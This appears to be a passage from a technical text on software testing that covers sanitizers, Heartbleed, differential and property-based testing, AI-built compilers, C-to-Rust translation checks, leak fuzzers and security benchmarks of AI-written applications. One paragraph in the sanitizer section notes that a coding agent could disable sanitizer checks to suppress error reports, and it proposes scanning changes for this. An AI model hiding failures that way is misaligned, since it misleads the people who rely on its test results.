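An access can also jump over a red zone. If a program writes to position 500 of a 100-byte array, it may hit another valid object, and AddressSanitizer then reports nothing. The original version checked only the first and last bytes of a bulk copy, so it could miss a long copy that ended inside another object. A fuzzer that tries many positions and lengths has a good chance of hitting a red zone. Wider red zones should help, but Serebryany and colleagues found no more bugs in Chromium when they increased the width beyond the default or enlarged the quarantine. A program that frees enough memory can still push an old block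 out of the quarantine and make a late access to it look valid.

Checking only one shadow byte per access leaves a rarer gap. A four-byte write that starts six bytes into an eight-byte array runs two bytes past the end, but the check covers only the eight-byte group where the write starts. UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer can catch this write because its starting address is not a multiple of four.

ThreadSanitizer can miss a race because of the order in which the threads ran. Suppose one thread writes a value and then takes and releases a lock, while another reads the value while holding the same lock. If the first thread gets the lock first, the lock forces the write to come before the read, and ThreadSanitizer reports nothing. If the second thread gets it first, nothing forces the read and the write into a fixed order, and ThreadSanitizer can detect the race. LLVM has an option, off by default,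 that inserts short delays to make unusual orders more likely.

AddressSanitizer also misses most errors inside libraries compiled without it, although it checks calls to some common functions. ThreadSanitizer can both miss races and report false ones when a program uses libraries compiled without it.

Sanitizers can also have bugs. During its development, AddressSanitizer raised false alarms on structures with three one-byte fields, because the compiler had merged the reads of the first and third fields into one four-byte read. Its developers could notice this because correct programs were stopping. A bug that makes a sanitizer skip a check is harder to notice because it produces no report.

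Developers can turn sanitizer checks off. A one-line attribute exempts a function from AddressSanitizer, and a program can detect that it was built with AddressSanitizer and run different code. Both features have legitimate uses, but an agent could also use them to suppress an error report. A script can search each code change for the known ways of doing this.

### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use for encryption, and it closely resembled `read_name` without its length check. To test whether a connection was still open, a client could send the server a short message and state its length, and the server would send the message back. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the real one. A client that sent one byte but stated a length of 64 kilobytes got back nearly 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which could include passwords and private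 encryption keys. The server normally kept running. OpenSSL released the faulty code in March 2012, and the flaw became public only in April 2014.

A year later, Böck rediscovered the flaw with AFL and AddressSanitizer, using a fairly simple setup that required no knowledge of how the bug worked (*How Heartbleed could've been found*, 2015). The run took six hours, according to Wheeler (2015). Google's *Finding Heartbleed* has since turned the flaw into an exercise, in which ClusterFuzz, the system that runs OSS-Fuzz, reports it as a read past the end of a heap buffer.

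Böck already knew that this version of OpenSSL contained a serious flaw, which helps in choosing a target and deciding how long to keep going. Böck also had to store network packets as files so that AFL could mutate them. Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, called this clever but doubted it would scale far beyond the opening exchanges of a few protocols. Still, once an input reaches such a flaw, AddressSanitizer is very good at detecting it.

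Leaks of this kind are fairly common among bugs that fuzzers find. Ding and Le Goues, in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, examined 23,907 reports from May 2016 to October 2020. About 14% were reads past a buffer, reads of freed heap memory or uses of uninitialized values, all of which can expose confidential data. Sanitizers can detect these leaks, but they miss leaks that involve no memory error.

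### What remains in memory-safe languages

Agents can avoid most memory errors by writing in Rust, Go, Python or Java. These languages check that array accesses are in bounds as the program runs. Go, Python and Java also free memory automatically, and Rust's compiler rejects ordinary code that could use memory after freeing it. If an agent wrote `read_name` in Rust and forgot the length check, the program would panic (stop in a controlled way) before reading out of bounds. A fuzzer would find this panic without a sanitizer. The bug would also do less harm because an attacker could interrupt the service but not read its memory.

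Some of the errors that sanitizers detect can still occur in Go, Java and Rust. Go and Java let integers wrap around silently. Rust checks for integer overflow by default only in debug builds, so testers should fuzz Rust code with the check on. Go programs can also have data races, and Go's race detector is built on ThreadSanitizer.

Rust programmers can mark a block of code as unsafe, which lets them use pointers that the compiler does not check. Python and Java programs often call libraries written in C. Memory errors can occur in both the unsafe blocks and the C libraries, and AddressSanitizer can find them if developers compile that code with it. A project that fuzzes only the Python layer may miss an overflow in the C library underneath.

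In Python and Java, most failures a fuzzer reports are unhandled exceptions. These take more judgment to assess than memory errors, because a program that reads files should often raise an exception when a file is malformed. Whoever writes the harness has to list the exceptions that count as normal. If the list is too short, people waste time on false alarms, but if the harness ignores every exception, it hides real bugs.

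Programs in any language can run out of time or memory. An attacker can exploit this to make a service unavailable, but fuzzing reports of these failures are often hard to act on. In Ding and Le Goues's data, developers or the fuzzing system could not reliably reproduce 30% of timeouts and 20% of out-of-memory errors, compared with 13% of all bugs. Among the reproducible ones, 21% of both kinds remained unfixed, compared with 12% of reproducible bugs overall.

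Many of the remaining bugs cause no failure. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry et al., 2026) cites a study of 790 bugs in Rust projects, in which only 3.8% involved memory and 53% were mistakes in implementing an algorithm. Assertions can expose some of these mistakes. The paper's OSS-Fuzz data groups failed assertions with other control-flow errors, which together make up 79% of Python bugs. Detecting wrong answers that violate no assertion requires a different oracle.

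## Detecting wrong answers with differential and property-based testing

The version of the GCC compiler that shipped with Ubuntu Linux 8.04 miscompiled a function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255, and the compiled function returned true. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports many bugs like this. Neither crashes nor sanitizers reveal such errors, so a tester has to know the right answer to detect them.

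A person can write down the correct output for a hundred test cases, but not for the thousands of inputs a fuzzer generates every second. Testers call this the oracle problem.

### Three sources of an oracle

The oracle can be a second program, as in differential testing, or a stated rule, as in property-based testing. A third option, metamorphic testing, runs one program on two related inputs and checks whether an expected relation holds between the outputs.

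A function that sorts a list of numbers can illustrate all three. A tester could compare its output with that of another sorting function, check that the output is in order, or shuffle the input and check that the output stays the same. With Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, a test of two rules looks like this:

```python
@given(lists(integers()))
def test_sort(xs):
    ys = quicksort(xs)
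    assert all(a <= b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))   # in order
    assert Counter(ys) == Counter(xs)                # same numbers
```

Hypothesis generates 100 lists by default. If one breaks a rule, Hypothesis looks for a smaller one that breaks the same rule, which makes the bug faster to find.

A property-based test samples inputs to check that P(x, f(x)) holds for every valid input x, where f is the program and P is the rule. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, point out that a failure is usually a false alarm if the input was invalid or the program was never required to follow the rule.

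A single rule can also miss a lot. This table shows which checks catch three faulty sorting functions:

| Faulty function | Output in order | Same numbers | Same result after shuffling | Matches another sorting function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the list unchanged | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Drops duplicates | missed | caught | missed | caught |
| Sorts from high to low | caught | missed | missed | caught |

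Together, the two rules in the code catch all three faults. Comparison with another function also catches all three, unless that function has the same fault.

Metamorphic testing is useful when nobody knows the right answer, although it looks weak in the table. It checks relations between outputs. For example, a tester may not know how many of a database's millions of customers are over 40, but the number over 40, the number aged 40 or under and the number of unknown age must add up to the total. The database testing tool SQLancer relies on a relation between queries. Checking relations can also reveal some leaks, since changing one customer's private data should not change what another customer sees.

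### Csmith and YARPGen

Compilers suit differential testing well because several mature ones exist for the same language. Yang and colleagues built Csmith, which generates random C programs that end by printing a checksum of their global variables. The tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If two compilers agree and a third does not, the third is probably wrong.

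The hard part is avoiding programs that have more than one correct output. The 1999 C standard leaves 191 kinds of behavior undefined, so two compilers can treat such an operation differently without either having a bug. Csmith therefore analyzes each program as it generates it and wraps risky arithmetic in safety checks.

In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Adding their random programs to the existing test suites of GCC and LLVM did not significantly increase coverage, so many of the bugs were presumably in code those suites already ran.

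YARPGen, a later tool from the same research group, can use a different oracle. *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen* (Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, 2020) explains that the tool tracks the exact value of every variable while it generates a program, which is practical because the programs contain no loops. This gives YARPGen enough information to predict the output, so it could test a compiler when there is no other to compare it with, or catch a bug that all compilers share.

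Livinskii and colleagues nevertheless chose to compare compilers. A random program that triggers a bug can be very long, and developers need a version of a few lines. Reduction tools shorten the program by deleting parts of it, but many deletions would also change the predicted answer. When testers compare compilers, they can run the shorter program through each one again. YARPGen found more than 220 bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler this way.

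The approach also works well for other languages. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (2026) describes a similar tool for Solidity, the language of most Ethereum smart contracts, which are programs that often control money. The paper reports 25 bugs that made the compiler produce wrong code, 17 of which the tool found before the faulty compiler code reached production. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), a version of Csmith for OpenCL, a language for programming graphics chips, found more than 50 compiler bugs with "no false alarms to explain away".

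Agents have made such fuzzers quicker to build. SemiAnalysis' *finding miscompiles for fun not profit* describes a programmer who used Codex and Claude to fuzz ptxas, part of Nvidia's GPU compiler. The programmer expected a handful of bugs after a few weeks, but had 40 wrongly compiled programs after three days and about 80 in total after another week. Some of these failures probably share a cause.

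### Claude's C Compiler

The C compiler that Claude wrote shows what these tools add to an ordinary test suite. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The resulting compiler could compile a bootable Linux kernel and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture tests", which exercise difficult parts of the language.

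Carlini put most of the effort into tests that would keep the agents on track without supervision. One of these tests already used GCC as an oracle. When the agents got stuck on the Linux kernel, a script compiled most of its files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in a file that Claude's compiler had compiled. GCC was a good reference, but the agents compared Claude's compiler with it on existing software, not on random programs.

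According to a report on GitHub after the release, fuzzing showed that Claude's compiler had miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs, producing executables that behaved wrongly. The test suites had therefore left common bugs in place. These rates do not directly contradict the 99% pass rate, because one long random program can exercise many more combinations of features than one short test.

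Regehr (2026) then ran YARPGen on the compiler in a loop. Whenever YARPGen found a miscompilation, Regehr used a reduction tool to shrink the program to a few lines and asked Codex to fix the bug. One of these small programs divides 3,357,492,005 by 3 and should print 1,119,164,001. Most of the bugs involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between numbers of different sizes. Regehr compares them to the mistakes of someone who hadn't read the C standard carefully, and doesn't think the group's tools ever found a similar bug in GCC.

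After 11 fixes, about 200,000 YARPGen tests in one night found no more miscompilations. Regehr then switched to Csmith, and another 200,000 or so tests found none either. The Csmith result is stronger evidence because Codex had worked only from YARPGen's failures, and Csmith would probably have exposed fixes that worked only for YARPGen's style of program. The clean runs suggest that miscompilations of such programs are now rare, but Regehr expects more bugs in the parts of C that neither tool generates.

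In the later post on executable oracles, Regehr puts the number of miscompilation bugs at 34, and neither post explains the difference. The 11 are the bugs that Codex fixed in Regehr's copy of the compiler, and that figure is better documented because Regehr links to each fix. The 34 may include bugs that other people found, or may count several bugs for a single fix, but these are guesses.

The loop took little human time but some expertise. Codex went badly wrong once, when Regehr gave it a shortened program that contained undefined behavior. Regehr noticed and threw the work away. Regehr did not read the successful fixes closely enough to say whether they were good beyond passing the tests.

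### Comparing a rewrite with the original

Most programs have no equivalent of GCC to serve as a reference. But when an agent reorganizes existing code or translates it into another language, the old version can serve as one.

Many research groups use language models to translate C into Rust, mainly to eliminate memory errors. Each group checks its translations automatically and reports the share that pass. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) surveyed 34 such systems and re-tested all 11 that had released both the C and the Rust in a suitable, runnable form. Scripts ran both versions on generated inputs and compared every output.

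All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 caused wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the defective translations. For 81 of those, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. For three others, the check had used such an input but compared only part of the output. In this sample, poor inputs and broken harnesses caused many more of these misses than weak comparisons did.

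The system VERT approved a Rust translation that computed n² instead of n(2n − 1), so for n = 3 it returned 9 instead of 15. VERT had checked the translation with both a fuzzer and a model checker, a tool that tries to prove a claim for all inputs within a limit. The fuzzer's released command only replayed saved inputs, and there were none for this function. The model checker's harness limited the reference version's input to 0 or 1, always gave the Rust version 12, and never reached the line that compares the results. Even if the harness had given both versions the same input, 0 or 1, and compared the results, it would have missed the error, because n(2n − 1) and n² are equal at both values.

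Another system, Syzygy, tested its translated compression program on a million random inputs. Each was at least ten characters long, so the tests missed that the program produces no output when the input is empty. A third system, RustMap, translated the compression program bzip2. Every file the translation produced began with 5,000 zero bytes, so the ordinary bzip2 rejected it. RustMap's check passed anyway, because it first ran the output through a tool that recovers damaged files.

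Undefined behavior is the main source of false alarms here, as it is for compilers. When Hassnain ran VERT's fuzzer properly for 30 seconds per function, it reported failures in 24 of 36 functions known to be defective. It had found a real difference in only six of these. In the other 18, the C code had no defined result, so the Rust could not be wrong. For the main results, Hassnain counted a difference only if the C code ran cleanly under two sanitizers and gave the same result at several compiler settings. With these filters, Hassnain had to discard only 20 of 180 candidate defects, and four of those were hangs or failed builds.

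To measure how much these new tests would miss, Hassnain also planted small bugs in correct translations, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. The tests caught 91% of the planted bugs for one system but only 20% for another, a set of rewritten Unix commands. Of the 935 bugs that the tests missed in those commands and that Hassnain could not show to be harmless, 619 were in code that the inputs never ran, which patch coverage would have revealed. Planting bugs takes little human time and gives some idea of how far to trust a clean result, yet only one of the 34 systems came with a check that had been tested this way.

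Even a perfect comparison tests only whether the new code matches the old. In one of the 160 defects, the Rust is right and the original C is wrong. If an agent adds a feature, there is nothing in the old version to compare it with.

### Properties that agents write

Property-based tests can cover new features, but somebody has to think of the properties. Agents can now do much of this work. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025) introduced a prompt that makes a coding agent read a Python module, look for claims in its code and documentation, write property-based tests for those claims and run the tests. If the agent decides that a failure is a false alarm, it revises the test. Otherwise it writes a bug report with an input that reproduces the failure.

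With Claude Opus 4.1, this agent examined 933 modules from 100 Python packages and reported 984 likely bugs. Its creators reviewed 50 reports and judged 28 to be real bugs, a false-alarm rate of 44%. They had drawn the 50 from the 80% of reports that a language model ranked highest, so the rate for all 984 was probably higher.

Naziri and colleagues tried the same agent with newer models on ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSH, GCC and PyTorch. Many of these programs take input in their own language, which makes valid inputs hard to generate. The researchers filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports that other people had filed after the model's training data ended. Of the other 136, maintainers confirmed 65, rejected 3 and had not yet answered 68. The false-alarm rate is 4% among the reports that maintainers answered, but it would rise to 52% if every unanswered report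 were also wrong.

The setup took little human work. Three of the five kinds of program needed a harness, and each took about 30 minutes to write with a model's help. The agent wrote the input generators and the properties itself. In 78% of the tests, the property came from a statement in the program's documentation.

The agent and the specialized fuzzers found different bugs. Over 12 hours on GCC and Clang, two fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes and the agent found 4, with no crashes in common. The fuzzers also reached more of the compilers' code. But most of the bugs the agent found were wrong results, which those fuzzers cannot detect because they check only for crashes. Naziri and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a fuzzer generate inputs and check properties that a model has extracted from the documentation.

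Some documented behavior is hard to check because the program does not show it. For example, cronie, which runs scheduled jobs on Linux, doesn't display how it interprets a line of its schedule. A test can reveal this only by exceeding one of cronie's limits.

Bug reports also omit the bugs that an agent missed. *PBT-Bench* (2026) measures how many agents find, using known bugs in 40 Python libraries. Models proposed the bugs, and the researchers reviewed them and chose ones that the libraries' own tests do not catch. The best agent found 83%. Sixteen combinations of models and prompts together reliably found 99.5%, 12.7 percentage points more than the best single combination. Different models evidently overlook different bugs, so it is worth running more than one.

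These results come mostly from established software, whose documentation predates the agent's work. When one agent writes the code, the documentation and the tests, a misunderstanding of the task can end up in all three. The faulty code then satisfies the property, so the test passes.

### Comparing generated versions with each other

If there is no older program to compare against and no trustworthy property to check, one option is to have a model write the program several times and compare the results. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi et al., 2026) defines a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a randomly generated input. It defines the model's error as the probability that one generated program gives the wrong output on such an input.

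Measuring the error requires the right answers, while measuring incoherence does not. The two are related by a simple inequality:

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The probability that they disagree is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong, which is twice the model's error rate when the same model generated both. So if two generated programs disagree on 10% of inputs, the model's error rate on that task is at least 5%.

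Valentin and colleagues tested 16 language models on MBPP and HumanEval, two standard sets of short Python tasks. For each task, a model wrote ten programs, and a fuzzer generated 1,000 inputs. Among the tasks with at least some wrong outputs, the programs disagreed with one another on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. The often-quoted figure of two-thirds is therefore a share of tasks on which the model made errors, not strictly of faulty programs. A disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong.

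Differential testing produces no false alarms when each input has exactly one right answer, but real tasks often allow more than one. For example, if a request does not say how to order two customers with the same name, two correct programs can return them in different orders, and someone has to look into the difference.

Generating more programs improves detection much more than testing more inputs. With GPT-4o on MBPP, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the faulty tasks, ten detected 72% and fifty detected 81%, though fifty cost five times as much to generate as ten. Raising the number of inputs from 100 to 10,000 improved detection only from 68% to 74%. This suggests that most of the missed errors went undetected because the programs were wrong in the same way, rather than because the errors appeared only on rare inputs.

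### Errors that versions share

To see why shared errors are such a problem, suppose two versions of a program are each wrong on 2% of inputs. On 1% of all inputs, both give the same wrong answer, and they never give two different wrong answers to the same input.

| Inputs | Version A | Version B | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | right | right | agree |
| 1% | wrong | right | disagree |
| 1% | right | wrong | disagree |
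| 1% | wrong | wrong, same answer | agree |

The two versions disagree on 2% of inputs and give the same wrong answer on another 1%. If an agent correctly repairs every disagreement, the versions will agree on all inputs but still be wrong on that 1%. Further fuzzing cannot reveal these errors by comparing the two versions.

If the errors were independent, both versions would be wrong on only 0.04% of inputs (2% of 2%), and comparing them would expose nearly all the errors. The value of the comparison therefore depends much more on how the versions were written than on how many inputs the fuzzer tries.

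When two versions give the same wrong answer, a third version that gets the right one reveals the problem by disagreeing with them. But a majority vote would pick the wrong answer, so a person or another oracle has to decide which answer is correct.

Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult part of a problem. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system uses the majority's answer. Engineers once hoped that the teams would make different mistakes, but Yang and colleagues cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) that found a substantial number of correlated errors between such versions.

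Compilers seem to be an exception. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs occur in the stages that transform a program's internal representation, which differs from compiler to compiler. Livinskii and colleagues also found shared bugs to be very rare.

Programs from a single language model are much less independent, because the same training produced all of them. In Valentin and colleagues' experiment, when a model's ten programs showed no disagreement on an MBPP task, their outputs were still wrong 19% of the time on average, compared with 30% across all tasks. Agreement was therefore only modest evidence of correctness. On HumanEval, the corresponding averages were 5% and 11%. Some of the shared errors may be faults in the benchmarks, whose task descriptions are sometimes ambiguous.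 The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and today's models would make fewer errors on such short tasks, but that does not make the remaining errors more independent.

Making a model's output more random increases the variety of its programs. Raising GPT-4o's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0 improved detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Using models from different companies might add more variety, as the *PBT-Bench* results on finding bugs suggest. Neither method helps if the request is misleading. If a customer asks for a 10% discount on orders "over $100" and means to include orders of exactly $100, every version of the program may exclude them. A single test written by someone who knows what the customer meant would catch the error in every version.

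## Logic, authorization and information-exposure flaws

Many of the most serious flaws in web applications are logic flaws and information exposures. In these cases, the program sends correct data to someone who should not have it, or carries out a valid request from someone who was not authorized to make it.

### Another customer's invoice

Suppose a coding agent writes this function for a shop's website:

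```python
@app.get("/invoices/<int:number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    invoice = db.find_invoice(number)
    if invoice is None:
        abort(404)                # no such invoice
    return jsonify(invoice)
```

Customer A has invoice 1041. Customer B logs in and requests `/invoices/1041`. The function confirms that B is logged in, finds the invoice and returns it with status code 200, the code for success. B now has A's address and purchases, and can get other customers' details by counting up or down from 1041.

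The function doesn't check that the person requesting an invoice owns it. No sanitizer can detect this, because every memory access is valid and every operation has a defined result. Two requests, one for an existing invoice and one for a missing one, are enough for full patch coverage. A fuzzer logged in as B could download every invoice in the shop without reporting a failure. It would be more likely to report something if the agent had forgotten to handle missing invoices, a much less serious mistake.

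A test with two accounts catches the flaw:

```python
def test_invoice_is_private():
    number = customer_a.create_invoice(total=120)
    assert customer_a.get(f"/invoices/{number}").status_code == 200
    assert customer_b.get(f"/invoices/{number}").status_code == 404
```

The test also checks that A can read the invoice, because otherwise a function that rejects everyone would pass. The test relies on the rule that only the customer who received an invoice may read it. This rule appears nowhere in the code, so somebody had to state it. A real shop's rule is probably longer, since accountants may need to see every invoice and A may be allowed to share one with B. Whether a response is a privacy breach or intended behavior therefore depends on the application.

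### Noninterference

A more general rule covers many kinds of leak. The tester first divides a program's inputs and outputs into secret and public ones, where "public" means anything that a potential attacker can supply or see. A program satisfies noninterference if changing the secret inputs, while the public inputs stay fixed, never changes the public outputs. If *P*(*p*, *s*) is the public output for public input *p* and secret input *s*, then:

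*P*(*p*, *s*₁) = *P*(*p*, *s*₂) for all *p*, *s*₁ and *s*₂

In the shop, B's request is the public input, the total on A's invoice is a secret input, and the response to B is the public output. If the total changes from $120 to $500 and B's response changes with it, information has flowed from A to B. If the shop checks ownership, B gets the same 404 for both totals.

A single run cannot show that a program violates noninterference. Suppose a program receives the public input 3 and the secret input 5, and outputs 1. It may have computed the 1 from the secret, but a program that always outputs 1, and so leaks nothing, would behave identically on that run. To tell the two programs apart, the tester needs another run with the same public input and a different secret. *Hyperfuzzing* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2023) calls such a pair of runs a hypertest. This is a form of metamorphic testing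 in which the two outputs should match.

Testers can sometimes detect a leak in a single run by setting a password to a long random string and searching the log files for it. An exact match is convincing evidence of a leak because the string would almost never appear there by chance. This works well for secrets that a program copies into its logs or error messages, but it misses secrets that the program encodes first or reveals only through a yes-or-no answer.

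Noninterference is also too strict for many useful programs. A password check has to accept the guess "apple" when the stored password is "apple" and reject it when the password is "pear". Its public output depends on the secret, so every working password check violates noninterference. For a random four-digit PIN, each rejection rules out one of 10,000 possibilities, and an attacker needs about 5,000 guesses on average. If the check also reveals how many leading digits are right, 40 guesses are always enough. Noninterference forbids both the rejection, which is intended, and the digit count, which is a serious flaw, so somebody has to specify how much the check may reveal.

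### Fuzzers for leaks and timing differences

Blackwell and colleagues built LeakFuzzer, an extension of AFL++ that searches for hypertests automatically. The tester's harness separates the secret part of each input from the public part, and LeakFuzzer mutates either or both. It stores a short hash of every input and output. When a public input recurs with a different secret and produces a different output, LeakFuzzer runs the input another 100 times. It discards the input if the output varies across those runs, and otherwise saves it as half of a leaking pair. Because it stores the results, LeakFuzzer can compare 1,000 secrets for one public input in 1,000 runs, instead of the 999,000 needed to run every possible pair separately.

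The researchers ran LeakFuzzer 20 times for up to 24 hours on each of ten C and C++ programs with known leaks, seven of which came from reported vulnerabilities. It found each leak in at least 40% of the runs, including one in the PostgreSQL database, which has 905,000 lines of code. Ordinary AFL++ with sanitizers found three of the ten leaks, and a model checker found one more.

Six of the leaks came from the program's design and involved no memory error. For these, the researchers tried DataFlowSanitizer, which labels secret data and follows the labels as the program copies it. It found one. In three of the programs it missed, the secret decides which branch the program takes, as in this example:

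```c
if (secret > 2) return 1; else return 0;
```

The function returns a constant, so no labeled data reaches the output, yet the result shows whether the secret is greater than 2. LeakFuzzer detects this because it compares outputs, regardless of how the program produced them. Sanitizers were faster on the leaks they could detect. MemorySanitizer exposed Heartbleed in about 40 minutes on average, while LeakFuzzer took about 11 hours in the runs that succeeded. LeakFuzzer was slower because a short over-read often leaves the output unchanged.

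The 100 repeat runs remove most false alarms from random behavior, but they would also hide leaks on a website where every page contains the current time or a random token. Every response would vary between runs, so LeakFuzzer would discard it along with any leak it contains. Testers would have to remove such fields first. LeakFuzzer would also report every correct password check.

*NIFuzz* (Blackwell, Becker and Clark, 2025) addresses the password problem by estimating how much information a program releases. On 14 programs, including eight with real vulnerabilities, the tool detected all the known leaks and estimated their size well. A tester could use these estimates to allow small releases and report larger ones, though a person still has to choose the limit.

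Programs can also leak secrets through their running time. A check on a four-digit PIN that compares digits one at a time and stops at the first mismatch runs slightly longer for each correct digit. An attacker who can measure this needs at most 40 guesses, even if the program only prints "wrong". DifFuzz, a 2019 fuzzer for Java, runs a program twice with different secrets and reports a leak if the number of executed instructions differs. QFuzz, its successor, also estimates the size of the leak. A similar tool for C and C++, ct-fuzz, checks that both runs take the same path and uses a model of the processor's cache to look for further differences. Blackwell and colleagues point out that these tools estimate running time with models, and real times vary between machines. A reported difference may be too small for an attacker to measure.

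### Fuzzing web services

Most fuzzers for web services look for crash-like failures. The survey *Fuzzing Frameworks for Server-side Web Applications* (2024) found that 72% of studies of such fuzzers detect failures through status code 500, which a server returns when it hits an unexpected error. A function can send invoices to users who aren't authorized to see them without returning that code, so this check would miss the flaw.

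Some fuzzers also check rules that apply to almost any web service. *Web Fuzzing Commons, Dataset, Guidelines and Evaluations to Support Experimentation* (2025) compares four fuzzers on a shared set of services. All four found server errors, and three also found delete operations that did not work. A failed deletion is a logic flaw that a fuzzer can look for without a description of the application, because deleted items should be gone in any application.

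Another general rule is that no application should accidentally turn a visitor's text into running code. Fuzzers use this rule to detect cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a page so that it runs in other people's browsers. The survey describes one called webFuzz, which submits a script that calls a harmless function and checks whether the call appears as executable code in the returned page. This rule produces few disputes about what the developers intended.

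Access control is harder to reduce to a general rule. Microsoft's fuzzer RESTler has an optional check that creates an item with one account and tries to access it with another. The check works without knowledge of the application if users' data is private by default. On a site where people publish posts or share documents, it raises false alarms until somebody lists the exceptions.

EDEFuzz looks for excessive data exposure, in which a server sends more data than the page needs. A shop might send a seller's home address to the browser and never display it, but anyone who inspects the traffic can read it. EDEFuzz deletes one field at a time from the server's response and checks whether the page still looks the same. If it does, the field was probably unnecessary. This check doesn't need a specification of what the server should send, but it can flag harmless fields and miss secret ones that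 the page displays. For example, if a page shows one customer another customer's whole invoice, EDEFuzz would treat every field as necessary because removing it changes the page.

Application-specific rules can catch much more, but they take more human time. *MobileCybench* (2026) includes 495 probes for 13 Android apps, or about 38 per app. Each probe is a small test of one security property. AI agents attacked the apps, and when a probe triggered, it showed that an attack had worked and which property the attack had violated. Building and running the benchmark exposed 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities, most of which the apps' maintainers have confirmed. The probes could detect flaws that the people who wrote them did not know about, because the probes describe what must never happen and the agents search for ways to make it happen. A project can reuse its probes after every change,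 as long as its rules stay the same.

### Cryptography, authentication and unsafe defaults

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) gives many examples of such flaws from an audit of 200 publicly deployed web applications that coding agents had written almost entirely.

One application stored users' access tokens in the browser after "encrypting" them with base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse without a key. A property-based test that encrypts a token, decrypts it and compares the result with the original would still pass. Another application called an encryption function that does not exist. Every call failed, but the application caught the error and continued without effective encryption. A fuzzer would have found this immediately if the agent had let the program crash.

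Missing authentication is similarly hard to notice in normal use. In one login function, the agent had left a note to add password verification later, and the deployed site logged in anyone who gave a registered email address. Tests with correct passwords would miss this flaw, but a tester could find it by trying a wrong password, which any login page should reject. In another application, the agent required an access key for new parts of the service but left 11 older functions open. To recognize that flaw, a tester has to know which functions are supposed to be public.

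Some leaks happen outside the running program. One application backed up its database to files and relied on the user to keep them out of the project's public code repository. The user didn't, and published customers' names, email addresses and hashed passwords. Fuzzing the application would never reveal this, but a script that searches each change for personal data or keys might.

Frameworks can prevent some of these mistakes through their default settings. In *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) asked the two agents to build the same web application in two code repositories, specifying its features but not its security settings, and then ran 33 exploit tests on the finished code. The differences in overall scores came mostly from the frameworks, so choosing a framework with safe defaults may improve a project's security more than switching agents.

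### How often AI-generated applications are exploitable

The best evidence comes from benchmarks that run attacks against generated applications. BaxBench, from 2025, tests models on writing the server side of a web application from a specification. It runs functional tests on each application, then tries exploits written by security experts. A successful exploit proves that the application is vulnerable, but an application that resists every exploit may still have vulnerabilities they missed, so the scores are upper limits on security.

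von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBaxBuilder*, used language models to produce a harder successor, AutoBaxBench, with 40 new applications. The best model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 83% of the tasks, but only 36% of its solutions both worked and resisted every exploit. More than half of its working applications were therefore exploitable. On the original BaxBench, the same model scored 81% and 60%.

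That model dates from 2025, and newer ones probably do better, but the problem persists. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports a BaxBench run from the same year in which a model, given no reminder about security, produced 26 working applications out of 28. Exploits succeeded against nine of the 26.

Existing code in a repository also affects whether agents write correct and secure code. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and GLM 5.3 on the same 96 tasks with different neighboring applications in the repository. Although the agents did not need these applications for the task, insecure ones lowered the share of correct and secure solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with an empty repository, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

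The effect was much larger on real C and C++ projects, where the agents had to rely on the surrounding code. There, 91% of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions avoided the memory error being tested when similar code elsewhere contained the right safety check, compared with only 42% when it did not. Telling the agents to be careful with existing code reduced the gap but did not close it. If the same holds for access control, one forgotten ownership check could lead agents to omit many more.

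Security companies report similar problems. Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* scores the best agent in April 2026, Cursor with GPT-5.5, at 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code. The tasks build on SusVibes, an academic benchmark covering 77 classes of vulnerability, according to Endor Labs' *Is AI Coding Safe?*. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) found known flaws in 45% of its tasks, using static analysis without running any exploits. Both companies sell security products. Veracode also chooses tasks with a tempting insecure solution, so its figure is weak evidence of how often ordinary code is flawed.

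### Which kind of check would reveal them

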